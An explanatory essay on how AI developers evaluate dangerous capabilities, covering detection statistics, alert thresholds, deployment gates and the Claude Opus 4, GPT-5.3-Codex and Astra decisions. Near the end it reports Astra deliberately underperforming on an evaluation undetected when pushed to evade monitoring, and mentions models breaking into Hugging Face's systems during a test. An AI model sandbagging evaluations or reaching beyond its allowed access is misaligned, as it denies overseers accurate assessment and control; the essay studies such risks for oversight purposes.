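Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For 520 prompts, this is true when *p* is above about 0.13%. The table shows how much each result changes the odds and in which direction.

| Risky model's harm rate (*p*) | No harmful outputs in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 13.7 times, toward acceptable | 6.8 times, toward acceptable |
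| 0.5% | 3.7 times, toward acceptable | 1.8 times, toward acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times, toward acceptable | 1.5 times, toward risky |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times, toward acceptable | 1.9 times, toward risky |

The finding is correct but easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, a risky model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 replies, and an acceptable one between two and three. A single harmful output is fewer than expected from either model, so it also counts in the model's favor, though less than a clean result with no harmful outputs. Kaur notes this reversal, which begins at a rate of about 0.27%. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only between 0.13% and 0.27%, and both are weak evidence in that range. At 0.2%, a clean result changes the odds by a factor of 1.7 and a single harmful output changes them by 1.2.

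These figures compare two harm rates. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually tests whether the model can do something at all, and one success is much stronger evidence on that question. If testers reproduce a success with a method that has a 5% chance of a false positive, Kaur's likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. Kaur puts the ratio for a clean result at about 1, however many trials it covers, which would make the result almost worthless as evidence.

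That last claim holds only if the tests rarely bring the ability out. Kaur's own more general formula shows why. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test campaign finds the ability in a model that has it, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports the ability in a model that lacks it. The likelihood ratio for one clean campaign is

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, the ratio is 1/9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to reach the same ratio when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If *q*₀ is 85% instead, the ratio is only 2/3. One skilled campaign can therefore be better evidence than thousands of standard prompts, provided it rarely reports abilities the model doesn't have.

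Testers can estimate *q*₁ by running the campaign on a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results. This is the same remedy as planting known dangers in a safety test, and it is likewise weak for the first model to reach a new level of danger. No older model can serve as the reference for that model, so testers have to use an easier version of the task and hope that the result carries over.

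### What Kaur's calculations assume

The calculations for fixed prompts assume roughly independent trials with the same chance of harm. Prompts written from a shared template break that assumption, so the true limits are often worse than the calculated ones. Trials are even easier to miscount in an expert campaign. If a tester adapts each of 100 prompts to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed.

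The prompts also have to resemble what the model will face in use. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic, but they may still resemble real attacks. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks.

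Kaur's audit of eight test suites uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the harm rates. The suites have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 needed to exclude a 1% harm rate, but none has the 2,995 needed to exclude 0.1%. None is large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% rate, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

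The audit counts only the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the smallest suite. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz about safety. Neither tests whether a model will produce something harmful, so a suite can be large enough and still measure the wrong thing. The arithmetic still applies to capability evaluations, which often have far fewer independent tasks.

### Early-warning thresholds

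A developer can guard against misses by raising the alarm before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an alert threshold below each one, meant to flag a model that may reach the critical level before Google next assesses it. The distance between the two is a safety buffer. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable levels.

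The buffer has to cover both the elicitation gap and the progress that models make between assessments. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 70 on some scale, testing understates its ability by at most 10 points, and its ability rises by at most 12 points before the next assessment. The alert threshold should then be 48, because a model that scores below 48 has a true ability below 58 and will stay below 70 until the next assessment. This guarantees that no dangerous model gets through if both limits are right, but the limits are usually judgments. If testing understated ability by 20 points instead of 10, the guarantee would fail without anyone noticing.

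The drawback is that every model between 48 and 70 sets off an alarm before it is dangerous. For example, an extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro, reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that Google kept safeguards in place. If Google's assessment was right, those safeguards protected against a level of danger that neither model had reached, and any legitimate security work they blocked was a consequence of the early alarm. Gekker and colleagues also warn that people may lose trust in an overly strict evaluation and ignore it when a real danger appears.

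Google's framework allows the company to move an alert when a model reaches it but is still far from the critical level. That makes sense if new evidence shows that the buffer was too wide. But a developer that moves the alert every time a model reaches it no longer has any limit on misses. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds while designing the evaluation, so that nobody has to argue about them after seeing the results.

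### How wide the buffer has to be

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to calculate the chance that tests notice a model crossing a threshold. They put danger on a single scale and take the highest level that the tests detect as the estimate of the model's ability. The tests have a sensitivity *r*(*u*) at each level *u*, which is higher where there are more or better tests. If the model's true level is *y*, the chance that the tests place it at or above a threshold *a* is

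1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *a* to *y*.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, this becomes

1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *a*)).

When the model has just reached the threshold, *y* equals *a* and the chance of detection is zero. That chance rises as the model moves past the threshold, reaching 95% at a distance of 3/*k*. (As in the rule of three, the 3 appears because e⁻³ is about 5%.) A developer whose only alarm is set at the dangerous level will therefore tend to learn of the danger late.

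The formula also shows how far below the dangerous level to set an alert. In the next table, the dangerous level is 70, *k* is 0.1 per point, and models improve by 3 points a month.

| Alert threshold | Chance of an alert by the time the model reaches 70 | Months between reaching the threshold and reaching 70 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | 0% | 0 |
| 60 | 63% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 86% | 6.7 |
| 40 | 95% | 10 |
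| 24 | 99% | 15.3 |

Limiting the chance of a miss to 5% can mean up to 10 months of safeguards on models that are not yet dangerous, and limiting it to 1% can mean more than 15 months. Better tests shorten this period. If *k* were three times as high, a 10-point buffer would give the same 95% chance of an alert as a 30-point buffer does in the table, and the early safeguards would last at most about three months.

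Gaps in the tests have the opposite effect. If no test covers the range from 50 to 70, a model can improve across it without any change in its estimated level. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests close to current abilities, which track progress, and tests of more severe dangers, which limit how late a warning can come. They also find that competition between developers can leave too few resources for testing or keep developers from acting on the results.

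The model is more useful for reasoning about buffers than for certifying them. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the detection probabilities are usually hard to quantify, and real capabilities don't fall neatly on a single scale. The model also assumes that an AI system always fails tests above its true level, so it leaves out the false alarms that occur when a system passes such a test using memorized answers.

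## Deployment gates and the default when evidence is unclear

A deployment gate assigns an action to each possible result of a model's evaluations. The evaluations may show a dangerous capability, rule it out, or be inconclusive. Ruling out a capability gets harder as models improve, so evaluations of the strongest models are often inconclusive, and the gate's default action then applies.

### Three rules for the same evidence

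Suppose a new model does much better than its predecessor on questions about handling viruses, and the outside biologists who tested it are uneasy. Nobody has shown whether an amateur could build a weapon with its help. A developer could follow any of three rules.

| Rule | Danger ruled out | Evidence unclear | Danger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless danger is shown | Release | Release | Add safeguards or hold back |
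| Add safeguards unless danger is ruled out | Release | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards |
| Hold back unless safety is shown | Release | Hold back | Hold back until tests show that safeguards work |

The first rule flags risk. The other two certify safety, but they differ in what the developer may do until the evidence is clear.

The cost rule helps to choose between releasing a model without safeguards, releasing it with them, and holding it back. Suppose the loss is 1,000 from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, 10 from the legitimate work that safeguards block, and 100 from holding the model back. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous and *m* is the share of the harm that gets past the safeguards, the expected loss is 1,000*p* for release without safeguards and 10 + 1,000*mp* for release with them.

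| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release as it is | Safeguards that stop 95% of the harm | Safeguards that stop 80% | Hold back |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | 11 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| 60% | 600 | 40 | 130 | 100 |

With these invented costs, safeguards that stop 95% of the harm are the best choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. They are therefore the best choice even when unclear evidence leaves the developer unsure whether the chance is 5% or 50%. If the safeguards stop only 80% of the harm, holding the model back is better when the chance is above 45%. For a model that anyone can download, safeguards may stop almost nothing. If so, holding it back is better than releasing it when the chance is above 10%.

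None of the three rules has a known error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a rule misses at most 5% of dangerous models, a developer would need to test it on at least 59 models known to be dangerous, and no developer has that many. A gate can lean toward certifying safety, but it cannot guarantee a miss rate the way a calibrated filter can.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Until 2026 it set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. The first version, from 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold buffer below the danger level. Anthropic dropped both in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and nobody could say with confidence how wide the buffer should be.

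The 2024 version instead required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that a model needed the next level of safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. This is the second rule in the table.

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the threshold,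 but could not rule it out.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to keep attackers from stealing the model. The company wrote that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

The test results were only part of the reason. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not it found them necessary, so that it could practice before it needed them. The default did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4, because it improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

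### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI rates a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in this area.

OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a passing threshold. Because the tests are easier than real attacks, OpenAI considers failing any one of them enough to rule out a High rating, but doesn't consider passing all three enough to establish one.

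GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough. The clearest improvement was in simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. On CVE-Bench, the test linked to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about three runs out of 102. If the two models had differed only on that test, chance could easily have explained why one passed and the other didn't.

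Some evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex did not warrant OpenAI's High capability rating. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios under realistic constraints, and it solved none. A developer that releases unless danger is shown could have relied on that result. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that rating.

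Those safeguards were lighter than readers may expect from the label. Logged-in users could use the advanced capabilities by default, while OpenAI monitored conversations and recorded each account's violations. Frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

OpenAI also applies a cautious default to individual test questions. If a model refuses to answer a biology question, the company counts the refusal as a success when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, so refusals cannot make the model look less capable.

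### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's next rating above High is Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

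On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

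OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. The pause was closer to the third rule, since each activity had to stop until it met the requirements.

Later that month, the company went further and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a type of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause is an imperfect example of the default, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the early evidence about Astra, and a separate incident in which other OpenAI models got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

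By September 1, the evidence had become clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

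OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The company's gate allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so once OpenAI had shown the danger, the decision depended on how good the safeguards were. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers and account monitoring, supplemented the model's refusals. OpenAI limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers at first. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

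OpenAI itself judged that these measures were enough, and it set no number for "sufficiently". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have passed.

Tests of Astra also showed why later models may be harder to clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI saw this only under such instructions, but a low score from a model that can do this is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability being tested.

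### The zone of ambiguity

The default protected against the possible danger from Opus 4 but did not settle whether the danger was real. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

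Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

Anthropic added safeguards to its own models even though the evidence was unclear. One purpose of its thresholds was to persuade governments and competitors to do the same once a model reached one, but Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. A company can reasonably assume danger when it restricts its own product, while a government usually has to show that the danger exists before it restricts everyone's.

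Anthropic also said it revised the policy because the political climate had turned against regulation and because one company could hardly meet the policy's highest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND found in a report that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

### What replaced the old rule

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends that developers whose models reach certain thresholds make "a strong argument" that the models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. This recommendation is the third rule, but Anthropic does not commit to following it if competitors do not.

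Anthropic does commit to keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, so the protections that the old default had triggered stayed in place. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. This requirement is closer to the cost rule than to a cap on misses, because a large enough benefit can justify a known risk.

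The policy requires delay only in certain circumstances. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that signals a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
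| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies. That situation seems at least as likely as the two the promises cover. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other cases too, but it would decide whether to do so at its own discretion.

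New thresholds have not ended the ambiguity. Anthropic revised its definition of dramatically faster AI research in April and again in July, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether to count a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, keeping overall progress constant. Anthropic decided not to count it.

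### Arguments over the revision

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, sets out the case on both sides. Their main concern is that the new policy no longer implies that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, which they think makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to others, while a report that admits a high risk and then defends the release would probably attract less attention.

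The change could spread, because many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one feature such policies share is a commitment to halt development when safeguards lag behind capabilities.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a responsible company stops while others continue, the least careful developers could set the pace. Williams and Freund largely agree. They add that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that the Risk Reports cover some models used only inside the company. They first reacted negatively to the change, but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the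 company would not follow.

Another argument for the change is that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. Rules that certify safety also have this problem, since a developer facing a pause has a reason to accept a weak argument that the danger is ruled out. Dropping the pause reduces the incentive, but it also means that finding a danger has weaker consequences.

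Outside review would reduce the problem without giving up the pause. Anthropic writes that the best system would probably have third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework". Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

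### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A gate that requires one is a rule that certifies safety. The developer has to make the argument, and if the evidence is too unclear to support it, the model does not move to the next stage.

Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to predict, which makes it difficult to argue for safety as rigorously as aviation does.

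OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the approach from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and use by the public, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the model trains without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

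Dividing the process this way lets OpenAI require stronger evidence when a mistake could do more harm. If reviewers wrongly approve a training run in an isolated environment, OpenAI may be able to stop it before it harms anyone. After a wrongly approved public release, the company can withdraw the model but cannot recall an exploit that someone has already written with it. A single gate just before release would also come too late for a model like Astra, which could do harm during development.

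A safety case limits misses only if the reviewers reject unsound arguments. Suppose 1 in 5 of the arguments they see is unsound, and they accept 95% of the sound ones. If they also accept 10% of the unsound ones, 2.6% of the accepted arguments will be unsound. If they accept half of the unsound ones, perhaps because they work for a company that is eager to release, that share rises to 11.6%.

### Whether a default that always applies carries information

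Critics can object that a cautious default becomes meaningless once it applies to every model. If a developer can never rule out a danger, the statement "we cannot rule it out" describes the limits of its tests rather than the model.

To put numbers on the objection, suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous capability and that the default always applies to them. If the default also applies to 10% of harmless models, a model it applies to has a 71% chance of having a dangerous capability. That chance falls to 24% if the default applies to 80% of harmless models, and to 20%, the same as for any new model, if it applies to all of them.

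Developers have not applied the default to every model or every area. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the weapons threshold to release it without ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.2-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Even for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI ruled out a High rating in a different area, the ability to improve AI systems, where the threshold is the performance of a good mid-career research engineer. The first application of the default to a model in a given area therefore provided some information.

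Later cases carry much less information about the model. OpenAI treated the models in its GPT-5 series as High in biology, and a more capable successor is unlikely to be easier to clear. Two months before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news item, that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. Once a developer expects to apply the same safeguards to every new model, applying them to a particular model reveals almost nothing about that model.

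The safeguards can still be worth having, because a filter that blocks help with weapons prevents the same harm whether or not anyone is surprised that it is there. But the objection does undermine using the default to warn governments or the public, since Anthropic found that unclear evidence had failed to persuade them.

A developer can preserve some of the information by reporting whether it has ruled a danger out, failed to rule it out, or shown it, along with the test results behind that judgment. OpenAI did this with Astra, announcing on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capability and on September 1 that the model had it. The developer should also state what evidence would let it remove the safeguards, and should keep looking for that evidence. Otherwise a temporary precaution can become permanent without justification.
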